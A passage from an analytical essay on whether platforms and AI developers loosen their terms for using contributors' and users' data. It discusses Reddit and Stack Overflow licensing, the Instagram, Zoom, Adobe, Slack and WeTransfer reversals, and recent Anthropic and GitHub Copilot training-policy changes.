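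The distinction affects how to test the five predictions. A researcher who counted only revisions of contributors' terms would have missed both 2024 sales. The same method could miss a change at a chatbot developer. If the developer's terms already let it use conversations to "develop and improve" its services, it can start training a new kind of model on them without revising those terms.

The Reddit deal also complicates the prediction about retroactivity. Google gained access to Reddit's archive, including posts from years before anyone discussed such a sale. The old licence already covered those posts, so Reddit did not have to change its terms retroactively. Users who accepted broad terms at the start have much less to argue with than people who gave their material under narrow terms, who can at least argue about whether new terms apply to it.

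### The effect on posting

The platforms might have lost more from the sales than they earned if many contributors had left. Posting on Stack Overflow collapsed, but most of the measured decline has a cause other than the sales.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compares weekly posts on Stack Overflow with those on four similar sites, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The method is called difference-in-differences:

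effect = (change on Stack Overflow) − (change on the comparison sites)

Subtracting the second change removes trends that all the sites share. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% relative to the other sites, and the gap grew to around 25% within six months. The votes posts received did not change, which suggests that people were taking good questions to ChatGPT as well as trivial ones. Those six months ended about a year before the OpenAI agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused this drop.

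*Good Question!* (2026) summarises research that found no comparable fall on Reddit's programming forums. This may be because their members have stronger social ties, which are harder for a chatbot to replace than answers are.

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) notes that traffic to Stack Overflow has kept falling since then. The later decline is harder to explain because chatbots improved while the company was signing its deals, suspending protesters and restricting downloads. To isolate the effect of the deals, a researcher would need to compare Stack Overflow with a similar forum whose users had the same chatbots but whose owner hadn't sold their posts. No published study appears to have done this.

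The best evidence that contributors react to AI training itself comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures for free. In 2020 it released a dataset of users' photographs for training AI. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (2024) examines how the photographers responded. Its main result, as reported in *Good Question!*, is that those whose pictures were in the dataset uploaded less and left the site at higher rates. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so switching to it cannot explain the change. But photographers sell similar work, so they may fear competition from AI more than someone who posts film reviews on Reddit.

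Reddit as a whole shows no sign of a mass departure. It averaged 73.1 million daily users in the last quarter of 2023, just before the licences. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m* (Rijo, 2026) reports 130.3 million for the third quarter of 2026, which is an increase of 78%. By then, growth had stalled and visits from search engines were falling. The figures suggest that most people either accepted the deals or never heard of them, but daily users include people who only read, so the figures could hide a loss of committed writers.

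### The AI developers as buyers

OpenAI and Google had made no promises to the people who wrote these posts, so the deals are poor evidence of how either company will treat promises to its own users. They do show that AI developers will pay tens of millions of dollars a year for ordinary people's questions and answers, and that they will accept a platform's permission without asking the writers. The accusations against Anthropic and Perplexity, if proved, would show some willingness to ignore another company's terms, which is different from breaking their own.

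A chatbot developer both collects conversations and trains on them, so it combines the roles of Reddit and Google. Because no sale takes place, it has no partnership to announce and no licence income to report to shareholders. Reddit's users learned roughly what their posts had earned because the company was about to sell shares and had to disclose its contracts. ChatGPT's users have no comparable figure for their conversations, and they could easily miss a new use that the existing terms already allow.

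AI developers also gain when people stop using public forums. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* calls users' interactions with ChatGPT the "exclusive property" of OpenAI. OpenAI's current terms do not give it exclusive ownership. But when a programmer asks ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow, other programmers cannot find the exchange, and OpenAI may be able to train on it. OpenAI can build a private collection of these exchanges without breaking any promise, because it never told users that their questions would be public.

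## The view that chatbot users are not like platform contributors

A sceptic would say that chatbot users have little in common with the volunteers who typed in track listings, because chatbot users get the answers they came for and still have their conversations after the company has trained on them.

Developers describe training as an exchange that also benefits users. OpenAI tells users that sharing content makes its models more capable in general and better at solving their specific problems. On this account, users benefit from today's answer and from a better model later. The sceptic's case rests on six differences between chatbots and the older platforms, some of which support it much more strongly than others.

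### Users get their answer at once

People who answered questions on Stack Overflow spent their time helping strangers. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe does no work for anyone else and would ask even if the company deleted every chat, so there is no shared project for the company to betray.

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) disputes the idea that people must know they are contributing. It describes billions of web users whose clicks and journeys produce neatly labelled data, sometimes without their noticing. A chatbot user who rephrases a failed request also produces useful data, perhaps without noticing. But this shows only that companies benefit from what people do. A bait-and-switch also requires an assurance or a reasonable expectation. People who don't know they are contributing have no expectations about the contribution, though they may have relied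 on a promise of privacy.

Ratings are harder for the sceptic to explain. A user who clicks thumbs up already has the answer and gains nothing from the click except perhaps a better model one day. A rating is therefore close to a corrected track listing, except that it also gives the developer a whole private conversation. Anthropic may keep that conversation for up to five years, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?*

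Developers also ask for data as if users were volunteers on a shared project. OpenAI's training switch is labeled "Improve the model for everyone", and Anthropic promises to use the data "solely to make Claude better for everyone". GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code, thanked users of its coding assistant Copilot for "contributions" that help "the entire developer community". King and colleagues argue that OpenAI's wording appeals to users' guilt by making refusal look selfish. A company that asks for data this way can hardly insist that its users are only customers. Still, a label on a settings page is weak evidence that users thought they were building something together.

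### Conversations are private

When Gracenote restricted its database, the volunteers lost access to something they had helped to make. For chatbot users, the main danger is the exposure of private information. King and colleagues point out that a conversation reveals more than a bare fact would. For example, a chat can disclose both that someone has HIV and that they caught it through drug use. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to look at chats to improve its models, unless the user has opted out, and it asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review or use.

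Most chatbot users would be pleased if a company kept everyone else from accessing their conversations. Restricting access hurt CDDB's contributors but would protect chatbot users, so the old complaint about enclosure doesn't automatically apply to them.

But a company can still change its terms to users' disadvantage when the material is private, and breaking a promise then does more harm. A listener whose track listing ended up behind a licence lost some convenience, whereas someone who described an illness because the company had promised not to train on their conversations cannot undo the disclosure. Developers know this, and the risk of lawsuits and public anger should make them more cautious than Gracenote was.

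Private chats can also harm the public without any change of terms. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* found that posting on Stack Overflow fell more for the most widely used programming languages, for which models have the most training data. Chatbots seem to have replaced the forum most for the languages where its posts had contributed most to their training.

### Training leaves the user's copy alone

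Users can paste a conversation into a competitor's chatbot even after a company has trained on it. GitHub says people who refuse training can still use all of Copilot's AI features.

Charging for a better model is not enclosure, though it may be unfair. A critic might object that users end up paying for models their own data improved. For example, someone could correct ChatGPT's mistakes for a year on a free plan and then find that the best model requires a subscription.

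A better complaint concerns how the benefits are divided between groups of users. Individuals supply their data by default, and GitHub expects it to improve Copilot "for all users", which presumably includes the companies whose own data GitHub leaves out. Even so, enclosure has the least support here of the five predictions.

### Some developers never promised not to train

Products that openly trained on chats from their first day don't meet the definition of a bait-and-switch, but some well-known products started with narrower terms. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic did not train on consumers' or businesses' data by default. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* said "We will not use your Inputs or Outputs to train our models, unless" and then listed exceptions such as safety reviews. According to heise online's *Opt-out required*,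 this policy had set Anthropic apart from its competitors until it changed in 2025. GitHub also widened its terms. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) told individual Copilot users that the company would "begin" using their interaction data on 24 April unless they opted out.

A developer that already trains on user data by default can still loosen its other limits. When King and colleagues compared policies in May 2025, Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they agreed. Either company could drop its limit without changing its main training setting. The lack of an earlier promise therefore rules out a bait-and-switch only for particular companies on particular points, not for the industry as a whole.

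### Fresh data may be worth more than old data

The enclosure argument rests on the assumption that a company's temptation grows with its stock of contributions. If old data loses value quickly, the company depends more on what users will send next, so it has more reason to keep them happy.

Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, tested how quickly text ages. They trained a small language model on Reddit posts from one period, tested it on later posts, and calculated how much fresh text would have produced the same accuracy. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of old text was as useful as 50 megabytes of current text. They also proved that if the subject has changed, even an unlimited supply of old data can be no more useful than a limited amount of new data. They advise small companies to build up a stock of data, and growing ones to discard older data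 and rely on the flow of new data. This is the opposite of the enclosure argument, in which the stock matters more as a company grows.

Feedback can lose its value for training much faster than text. The makers of the coding assistant Cursor train its models on scored outputs, using reinforcement learning. The calculation works properly only if those outputs came from the model that is now in training. After each update, the reactions already collected belong to an older model, so a two-year-old reaction is close to useless for this kind of training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor therefore releases a new version of its coding model, collects users' responses, trains on them and releases again, in a cycle of about five hours.

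Old conversations still have other uses. A developer can take an old prompt, have its current model write a new answer, and score that. How fast text ages also depends on the subject, as Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, found when they compared Reddit forums. They modelled the share of its original value that a dataset keeps as

value remaining after t years = e^(−μt)

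where μ is the rate of decay. The half-life, the time in which the data loses half its value, was about three years for world news, eight for Reddit as a whole and 67 for the forum on relationships. Much of what people tell chatbots is probably closer to relationships than to world news. These were small models that only predicted the next word, so the ranking of subjects is more informative than the exact figures.

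Anthropic's behaviour also suggests that older chats have some value. It keeps chats for five years if the user allows training. According to heise online, Anthropic explains this by saying that models released today began development 18 to 24 months ago, which accounts for about two of the five years. It may keep chats for the other three because it hopes to use them again, or because storage is cheap.

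A large future flow changes the result of the invented example from the enclosure argument. In year five, with a gain of 9, costs of 1 and future contributions worth 30, the company could lose just over a quarter of those contributions before the change stopped paying. Suppose instead that they are worth 100:

largest share it can afford to lose = (9 − 1) / 100 = 8%

If a tenth of contributors leave, the company gains 9 from the old data but loses 10 in future data and 1 in other costs, so it is worse off by 2. If the old data has also lost half its value, the company is worse off once more than 3.5% of contributors leave. Chatbot users can have the same effect without leaving, because those who switch training off withhold the same future data.

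All this assumes that the developer may already train on what users write next. If its terms forbid that, the future flow has no training value to lose, and new terms would unlock it:

gain from new chats = 100 × (share of users who stay) × (share of those who allow training)

If a tenth of users leave and 40% of the rest opt out, the developer gains 100 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 without using any old conversations. The change is worthwhile unless lost subscriptions and other costs exceed 54. So a large flow of new chats gives a developer that already trains on them a reason for restraint, but gives one that doesn't a reason to start.

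This weakens the prediction about retroactivity more than the prediction about direction. A developer that wants a steady supply of new chats can leave old ones alone and still get most of the data it wants, as Anthropic largely did in 2025.

### Businesses pay for confidentiality

A defender of the industry could say that the market is working normally, since customers who need confidentiality buy business plans, which exclude training by default.

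But individuals who pay don't get the same default as organisations. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, training is on by default for ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers, as it is for free users. All of them can switch it off at no charge. Organisations get a different contract, and this gap between them and individuals is what the prediction about plans would suggest.

The exception for feedback also leaves a gap in businesses' protection. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for training*, which covers its commercial products, the thumbs buttons work much as they do for consumers. An employee could easily click one without thinking about the employer's secrets.

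Anthropic has also changed the terms for some organisations whose prompts and outputs it had agreed not to keep. From June 2026, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required them to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted its most capable models, though Anthropic later exempted some. The stated purpose is to detect misuse that shows up only across many requests. This is weak evidence of a bait-and-switch, because the requirement does not allow training and the older models kept their old terms. But it shows that a developer can get concessions even from large customers when it has a model they want.

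### A forum answer, a medical chat and a bug fix

A published forum answer has almost none of the features that set chatbots apart. Its author writes for strangers and expects them to read it. It also keeps its value fairly well. In Reddit measurements by Valavi and colleagues, text about technology had a half-life of nearly 13 years. Yet training takes nothing away from the forum author, just as it takes nothing away from the chatbot user. Stack Overflow's archive became harder to copy because of the download condition, not the sale to AI developers. Training and closing off access are separate acts on forums too, so the sceptic cannot treat that distinction as unique to chatbots.

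The differences between chatbot users and platform contributors should make a bait-and-switch least likely in private medical chats. The user wants an immediate answer, nobody else is supposed to read the chat, and a scandal would be damaging. OpenAI's health feature is therefore a hard test of the bait-and-switch prediction. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) promised that the company would not train its foundation models on conversations in a separate health space. It also said that ChatGPT would suggest that people who raised health questions elsewhere move there for the extra protection.

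In July OpenAI opened the feature to users across the United States and let ChatGPT use their medical records in any conversation. OpenAI promised in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that it would not train on connected records or on conversations that used them, "regardless of the model-training setting". Other health chats followed the user's ordinary training setting. The promise therefore left out many health chats, because more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space.

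OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, still rules out training on the records themselves, but conversations that refer to them "may be used to improve our models depending on your ChatGPT settings". OpenAI says this is to make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant. A reply to a question about a cholesterol result will often repeat the number, so the conversation can contain much of what the record does.

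OpenAI gave a clear assurance about very sensitive conversations and, within four months, published terms that contradict it. This may fall short of a full bait-and-switch, because users can still turn training off or delete the chats, and it is unclear from the notice whether it covers conversations from before the change. The case is still strong evidence against the idea that privacy alone will keep terms stable. The sensitivity of the material seems to have protected the records but not the conversations about them. It may even have given OpenAI more reason to change the terms, because real health conversations are obviously useful for building a better health assistant.

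A programmer accepting a bug fix from a coding assistant is a more mixed case. The programmer immediately gets working code to keep, but accepting the fix also gives the company a skilled judgement that it was right, which the company can learn from without asking for a rating.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example of how this works. The model earns 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for making a suggestion is

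0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The reward is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns not to show less promising suggestions. The feature handled more than 400 million requests a day, so programmers' judgements matter a lot in aggregate, though any one programmer's matters very little.

Copilot's 2026 change made such judgements available for training. GitHub's list of the data it may use includes suggestions that the user accepted or edited, the code around the cursor and file names. GitHub excludes private repositories (non-public code collections) only "at rest". Copilot processes code from them while it is running, and GitHub may train on that code unless the user has opted out.

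The change applied to individual plans but not business ones, which fits the predictions about direction and plan. But an individual account can contain an organisation's code, so a user who accepts a bug fix may have no right to share the code around it. In response to the change, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars the use of personal Copilot plans on university code unless the user has switched training off and obtained written approval in advance.

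## The view that the outcome depends on who can object

Washington State University could respond to Copilot's new terms by setting a rule for everyone who works on its code, but a programmer working alone could only switch training off or leave. The third answer is based on this difference in power. On this view, most companies holding users' material will be tempted to loosen their terms, but the looser terms will last only where users, business customers and regulators are unable to penalize the company for them.

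Two companies may have much the same gain, G, in the inequality G > L + C, but the loss from people leaving, L, and the legal and reputational cost, C, depend on who the users are. On this view, CDDB's licence stayed in place because listeners never had to read it, and Reddit kept its API charges because the protesting moderators could not take the audience with them.

The main evidence comes from companies that loosened their terms and then backed down. Instagram did so in 2012, Zoom in 2023, Slack and Adobe in 2024, and WeTransfer in 2025. None of them is a leading chatbot developer, but every dispute after Instagram's was about AI training.

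### Permission for products that did not exist yet

Facebook bought the photo-sharing service Instagram in 2012. On 17 December that year, Instagram proposed new terms that would start on 16 January (Kallenbach, *Instagram's backflip*, 2012). One clause, quoted by Techlicious, allowed businesses to pay Instagram to display users' names, likenesses and photos in promotions "without any compensation to you". National Geographic warned that it might close its account, according to Justia Verdict's *Instagram’s Terms of Service Revision* (2012).

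Hern (2012) reported in *Instagram backs down, won't use photos in adverts* that Instagram's co-founder, Kevin Systrom, replied within two days that the company had no such plans and would remove the wording. Three days after the proposal, Instagram restored the advertising section it had used since October 2010. The other new provisions went ahead in January, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Instagram retreats following backlash*.

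In *Updated Terms of Service Based on Your Feedback*, Systrom admitted that Instagram had asked for permission to introduce "possible advertising products we have not yet developed". He said it would now finish its plans before explaining them to users. Instagram therefore gave up an option it was not yet using and remained free to ask again.

WeTransfer, a Dutch service for sending large files that the Italian company Bending Spoons bought in 2024, also asked for permission early. On 1 July 2025 it announced terms that would start on 8 August. PPC Land reported that the terms gave WeTransfer a perpetual licence to use customers' files for "new technologies or services", including machine learning models for content moderation. Digital Camera World's *Is WeTransfer using your photos to train AI?* explained that many customers send clients' work under confidentiality agreements. Some customers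 threatened a boycott.

The protest began on 14 or 15 July, and WeTransfer rewrote the clause on 15 July. The new version is a licence for "operating, developing, and improving the Service", with no mention of machine learning. The company said it had considered an AI moderation feature but had never built one. This case comes closest to a company dropping a real plan, although the plan was at an early stage.

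The rewritten clause appears unchanged in WeTransfer's *Terms of Service* (2026), below a list of headline promises that includes "Your content isn't used to train AI". But after winning the argument over AI, WeTransfer's users lost some of their means of objecting to the next change, because leaving became more expensive. Under the April 2024 terms, a subscriber who rejected an amendment got a refund for the unused part of the subscription. In the August 2026 terms for US users, the clause on amendments offers no refund, and subscribers who cancel partway through a paid period get nothing back for it.

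### Terms already in force

The video-meeting company Zoom changed its terms of service in March 2023, but few people noticed until the technology site Stack Diary wrote about them on 6 August (Piirainen, *Zoom Terms of Service Controversy*). The terms gave Zoom a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable, and transferable license" to users' content for purposes that included AI training, and the clause did not require Zoom to ask users first.

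Sankin (2023), a reporter at the news site The Markup, reported that on 7 August Zoom added a sentence promising not to train its AI models on audio, video or chats "without your consent". Its chief product officer, Smita Hashim, said Zoom trained on content only for particular features, such as meeting summaries, and only after customers had opted in to them. On 11 August Zoom (2023) ruled out training on any of this content, for its own models or anyone else's. Zoom took one day to make the first change and five to make the second, after the original clause had stood for about five months.

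Zoom made the largest concession of the five companies. By Hashim's account, it had been training on some customers' content with their agreement, and four days later it gave that up. It kept one category, "service generated data", which it regards as its own. Zoom could still use this data for AI, according to Gizmodo, which found no way to opt out. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded Zoom's promise not to train on customers' content as still in place in July 2026. If that record is right, the promise has lasted almost three years.

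Large customers needed the protest less. Zoom said that organisations buying directly from it had separate contracts, which the online terms did not affect. Boise State University's *Zoom is not using your university data to train AI* (2023) told staff and students that the university's own agreement took precedence. These customers had protected themselves before anyone complained, as we would expect if the third answer is right.

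Adobe, which makes Photoshop, also put new terms into force before most customers knew about them. Thacker (2024), in *Adobe updates its Terms of Use following artist backlash*, dates the change to 17 February 2024. In early June, a pop-up required users to accept the terms before they could keep working. The terms allowed Adobe to access users' content "through both automated and manual methods", and Fudzilla (2024) quoted further wording about using machine learning to improve Adobe's services. Artists feared that Adobe would train image generators on their work.

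Adobe published a clarification on 6 June, promised a rewrite four days later and released the new terms on 18 June. The new terms bar Adobe from training generative AI on customers' content unless they submit it to Adobe Stock, a marketplace for pictures. Adobe's chief strategy officer, Scott Belsky, said the company had never planned such training, according to Axios' *Adobe codifies pledge not to train AI on customer data* (2024). If so, Adobe clarified loose wording and gave up little by adding the promise.

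The terms Adobe (2025) published 16 months later still included the promise. They also still allowed Adobe to run automated analysis on files stored on its servers to improve its products, unless the customer opts out.

Adobe made a promise to subscribers, who could cancel, but it treated the people who sell pictures through Adobe Stock differently. It had already licensed their pictures, and it trained its image generator, Firefly, on them. Adobe paid these contributors a bonus but did not let them opt out. This contrast supports the third answer better than a comparison between companies does, because the owner and the technology were the same.

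### Slack kept its default

Slack, a workplace messaging service, changed the least. It trained machine learning models on customers' data unless they opted out. *Slack Updates AI Principles After Customer Data Training Uproar* (Devlin, 2024) reports that the protest began when Corey Quinn, an executive at another technology company, posted about the policy on X. Slack published an explanation on 17 May 2024, within days of the post, according to Stanford University IT's *Slack's Data Privacy* (2024).

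The earlier version of Slack's *Privacy Principles* described analysing messages, content and files "to develop AI/ML models". The revised version rules out using customers' data to develop generative models, the kind that write text, but describes the same analysis for other models, such as those that suggest emoji and channels. Slack did not change the default or the way to opt out. A workspace owner still had to email the company with a specified subject line, so an employee who objected could not opt out alone.

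Slack had a reasonable defence. In a copy of its statement dated April 2025, Slack (2025) said that its models learn from figures such as the time of a channel's last message and never directly access the text. Suggesting an emoji is also much less intrusive than training a chatbot on private messages. But people had objected to training by default, and Slack kept doing it. The Stack reported that many users closed their workspaces, but evidently too few did so to make Slack change the default.

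Slack also counts against the idea that business customers always escape. Its customers are largely organisations, and it included them by default.

### What the retreats share

The prediction that the policies would persist fails for three of the five companies. Instagram and WeTransfer withdrew their clauses before they took effect, and Zoom narrowed one already in force. Slack kept its default. Adobe is harder to classify because it kept its access to customers' content but added a limit on how it could use that content.

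All five companies had users whose work was at stake, such as photographers, designers and office staff. Users do not seem to have needed to be paying customers, since Instagram was free. Confidential material mattered in the four later disputes, while Instagram's users mainly objected to appearing in advertisements.

Companies may have conceded more when users could easily switch to a substitute. The investigative news group Bellingcat said it intended to stop using Zoom, and the president of Signal, a private messaging app, promptly advertised Signal's own video calls. WeTransfer's rivals reported more sign-ups within days, and one of WeTransfer's founders announced a competing service. Slack, which conceded least, is much harder to replace because a whole organisation has to move together. Five cases are too few to confirm this relationship.

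Wide press coverage is the hardest shared feature to interpret. It probably helped force the retreats, but it is also why anyone knows about them. If a company loosened its terms and nobody wrote about it, the change would not appear on a list like this one.

The companies also lost little by retreating, and this matters more for AI developers. Instagram and WeTransfer gave up products they had not built, and Adobe promised not to do something it said it had never intended to do. Slack was already using the data, and it continued. Zoom is a partial exception, but it sells meetings and could manage without training on them. A chatbot developer sells the model itself, so it would usually lose more by promising not to train on users' conversations. A protest against a chatbot developer would therefore probably achieve less than the five cases suggest.

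Nor does a retreat show that the attempt was a mistake. Let G be the gain if nobody notices new terms, r the cost of an embarrassing retreat, and q the chance that nobody notices:

expected result = qG − (1 − q)r

In an invented example where G is 9 and r is 1, the attempt is worth making whenever q is above 10%. Zoom's clause went largely unnoticed for five months and Adobe's for almost four, so q may be well above that. Quick retreats keep r low, so a company willing to back down can keep trying without losing much. Users can change this calculation by noticing sooner or by staying angry after the company has apologised.

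### Leaving a platform and leaving a chatbot

The third answer depends on how easily people can leave. WeTransfer was very easy to leave because its 2024 terms provided for permanent deletion of files after a set period, so a departing customer had little history to abandon, and recipients needed only a link. By contrast, someone who leaves Instagram loses their followers. An Adobe customer has 30 days after the subscription ends to move files off the company's servers, and then has to learn new software.

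Chatbots have weak network effects, meaning that a user benefits little when their friends join. A person can switch from ChatGPT to Claude without persuading anyone else to follow. In this respect chatbots are more like WeTransfer than Slack, so their developers have more to fear from unhappy users than Slack does.

But chatbots also accumulate information that is hard to move to another chatbot. An export tool can give the user a copy of old conversations, but another chatbot may not make good use of the file. Some chatbots keep a memory, a set of notes about the user's work, family or preferences that shapes later answers. The user can ask the old chatbot to write out these notes, then paste them into the new one. This keeps the main facts but may lose the details.

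Chatbots are even harder to leave once people use them for work. Someone who has connected a chatbot to their email, calendar and code has to set up each connection again if they switch, and an employee often has to use whatever the employer has bought. A casual user who asks for recipes can leave as easily as a WeTransfer customer, while one with three years of memory and a dozen connections is closer to the Photoshop user. So the share of people willing to leave should fall as they use chatbots for more things, and the enclosure argument depends on this. This is an inference from how the products work. Figures on how many people switch after a change of terms would be better evidence.

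Chatbot users can often also stay and turn training off, which Zoom's customers couldn't do at first. This option helps individual users but may weaken the protest, because the people most worried about training are the most likely to find the setting, and once they have used it they have less reason to campaign for everyone else.

Jesse Woo, a data engineer at The Markup and former privacy lawyer, told Sankin in 2023 that Zoom would have been smarter to use more cautious language and offer an opt-out, "sort of an illusion of choice" for the many people who never use one. Anthropic did offer an opt-out when it changed its consumer terms in 2025, as Wheeler recorded.

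### How many people refuse

The effect of a pre-set switch depends on how many people leave it alone. Let u be the share of users who never touch the setting, and a the share of the others who agree to training. The share whose data the company can use is

under opt-in: (1 − u) × a

under opt-out: u + (1 − u) × a

The gap between the shares of users who contribute data under opt-out and opt-in is exactly u, the share who never touch the setting. Suppose 80% never touch it and half of the rest agree. The company then gets data from 10% of users under opt-in and 90% under opt-out, even though nobody's opinion has changed. If everyone chose deliberately and half agreed, the figure would be 50% either way.

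The real value of u for chatbots is important but unknown. Woo's remark implies that it is high, but that is an experienced lawyer's judgement, not a count. Slack gave no figure for refusals when it defended its default. Indirect evidence suggests that few people look at the terms. For example, months passed before anyone made a fuss about Zoom's clause. Sankin also cites research by Isabel Wagner of De Montfort University on about 50,000 website privacy policies, which found that they quadrupled in average length between 1996 and 2021 and became considerably harder to understand.

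Users who refuse training have to find the setting and change it, so a low refusal rate would be poor evidence that users approve of training. A high rate would be more informative.

Companies have a respectable reason to prefer opt-out as well as a selfish one. Slack points out that one customer's refusal makes almost no difference, but its models get worse as more customers refuse. A customer who opts out still benefits from models trained on everyone else's data. If Slack asked each customer separately, many might refuse for that reason alone, and all of them would get worse search results. The same argument applies to chatbots, but it justifies training by default only if users would accept the arrangement once they understood it.

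### Whether protest changes practice

Critics of the third answer object that protest often changes a company's wording but not its practices. Slack is their best example, and they can also cite Zoom's use of service data and Adobe's automated analysis.

Woo's comparison of Zoom with a competitor, Webex, strengthens the objection. Webex's policy allowed it to monitor content as needed to "support or improve the provision of the Services". Woo thought this could probably cover AI training too, but Sankin said the language "feels a lot less scary". If that is right, Zoom's users were reacting to an unusually explicit list of rights, and a vaguer clause might have given the company much the same freedom without a protest. WeTransfer's rewritten clause is similarly vague. The company's promise not to train AI appears in the list of headlines above the terms, but the licence itself contains no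 such limit.

Companies have drawn a similar lesson. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy, AI Fears Jolt Companies to Rewrite Legal Terms of Use* (2025) reports that their lawyers now work with marketing staff to test how new terms will sound before releasing them. This can make the documents clearer, and Adobe now adds plain summaries, but it can also make terms less alarming without reducing what they permit.

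The wording of the terms still matters, so the objection goes too far in dismissing it. Most of these protests were about what a company might do later, and the terms determine what it may do without asking again. Woo warned that nothing stopped Zoom from changing its promise, and nothing stops Adobe from changing its own. But Adobe put its promise in the binding text as well as in the summary, so it would have to remove that sentence before training a generative model on its customers' files. After June 2024, some customers are likely to be watching for that change.

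## How AI developers have changed their terms since 2023

Between August 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic, GitHub and the workplace software company Atlassian rewrote their terms to let them use more of their customers' material to improve AI. OpenAI was already training on consumers' chats by default in 2023 and still does. OpenAI and GitHub have also at times given up uses of data that they once allowed themselves.

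These changes are the main test of the predictions that terms loosen as the user base grows and that the looser terms apply to individuals but not to organisations.

### Anthropic's pre-set switch

Until September 2025, Anthropic's privacy policy limited training to chats from users who had "explicitly opted in" (quoted in King et al.), with exceptions for safety reviews and feedback. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on chats from all consumer-plan users who did not refuse.

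Existing users saw a pop-up in which the training switch was already on. They could accept the new terms at once or wait until 8 October, 41 days after the announcement. After that, they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. New users chose when they signed up.

Wheeler notes that the old policy already let users enable training themselves, though Anthropic described the update as "giving users the choice" to let it use their data. Under the new terms, people who clicked "accept" without touching the training switch now allowed training.

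A pop-up that every user has to answer is still fairer than an opt-out setting deep in a menu. King and colleagues argue that most users will not opt out unless a company prompts them clearly or makes refusal easy, and Anthropic did prompt its users.

Anthropic also tied storage to training. It keeps chats for five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days, the earlier limit, if the user refuses. Anthropic had adopted the 30-day limit in *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*. Someone who left the training switch on therefore agreed to storage about 60 times as long. Users can't allow training without accepting the five-year storage period, although they can delete individual conversations, which also keeps those conversations out of future training.

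The new terms covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, from those accounts. They did not cover the plans for companies, governments and education, or the API, through which other programs use the model.

Anthropic said the data would make future models better at skills such as coding and reasoning, and would help its safety systems catch scams and abuse while flagging fewer harmless conversations. The safety reason is more closely tied to Anthropic's public image, but it doesn't explain why the company needed a new default, because the old policy already let it use conversations that its systems had flagged for safety review.

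### GitHub's changing rule for Copilot

GitHub's policy on training with Copilot users' interaction data appears to have changed more than once, so the 2026 change looks like a simple broken promise if the comparison starts in 2025. Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026), a post on a Japanese IT company's developer blog, lists the data as "not used" for training until 23 April 2026 and used by default from the next day. It adds that GitHub had trained on some users' data at first, then on nobody's. GitHub's older documents support this longer history, with some corrections.

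- October 2021: Copilot was still a preview, and GitHub listed "improving the underlying code generation models" among its uses of the data it collected.
- December 2022: GitHub's *Your AI pair programmer* gave the same purpose for individuals' data, but a setting let them stop the company from keeping their code. GitHub did not keep business customers' code at all.
- July 2023: GitHub (2023) told customers that individuals could "opt in and explicitly provide consent" to training on their code.
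- April 2024: GitHub's *The world’s most widely adopted AI developer tool* promised not to train on data from the Business and Enterprise plans. The promise did not mention individuals.
- December 2025: Microsoft's *Manage GitHub Copilot policies, features, and extensions for individuals*, a training course, stated that GitHub would not train AI models on individuals' data and that users could not switch such training on.
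- April 2026: GitHub began training on individuals' data unless they refused.

A Classmethod writer thought that GitHub had first trained only on free users' data. That cannot be right, because the 2022 page offered only two plans, both paid. The page does not give the default setting for individuals' code. If it was on, GitHub largely returned to its original rule in 2026; otherwise, the 2026 default was new.

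People who joined Copilot in 2025 had an unusually firm assurance. A Korean-language version of GitHub's help page still carried it, with the words "cannot be enabled", on 16 April 2026, three weeks after GitHub announced the change. The sentence was accurate for another eight days, but anyone who relied on that page alone had no warning of the change. By May the English version no longer had the sentence.

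The old help page also described a separate setting that let GitHub collect code snippets "for product improvements". When the rule changed, GitHub kept people who had already turned that setting off out of training. Everyone else on an individual plan had to opt out if they didn't want their data used, including programmers who had been happy to help with product improvements because GitHub ruled out model training on the same page.

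GitHub gave 30 days' notice, from 25 March to 24 April, and its announcement set no retention period. The change covered the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans. According to heise's *Only with opt-out*, GitHub exempted students and teachers who get the Pro plan for free. Users complained that they could opt out only for a whole account, not for a single repository. Others thought GitHub should at least offer a discount to people whose data improved the models it sold.

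GitHub's 2026 terms are narrower than its early ones in one respect. In 2022, GitHub shared individuals' data with Microsoft and with OpenAI, which supplied Copilot's model at the time. GitHub now promises not to give users' inputs and outputs to outside AI companies for their own training. The promise doesn't cover Microsoft, which owns GitHub and may use the data to develop AI. GitHub also warned that the list of covered products may grow.

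GitHub's main reason was that real programmers' data would improve Copilot's suggestions. It also wrote that its approach "aligns with established industry practices", and heise reports that the company pointed to similar terms at Microsoft, Anthropic and JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Anthropic had made the same move away from opt-in only seven months before GitHub's announcement.

### Atlassian's defaults by price

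Atlassian makes Jira for tracking tasks, Confluence for shared documents, and an AI assistant called Rovo. Its accounts belong to organisations, from small teams on a free plan to large companies.

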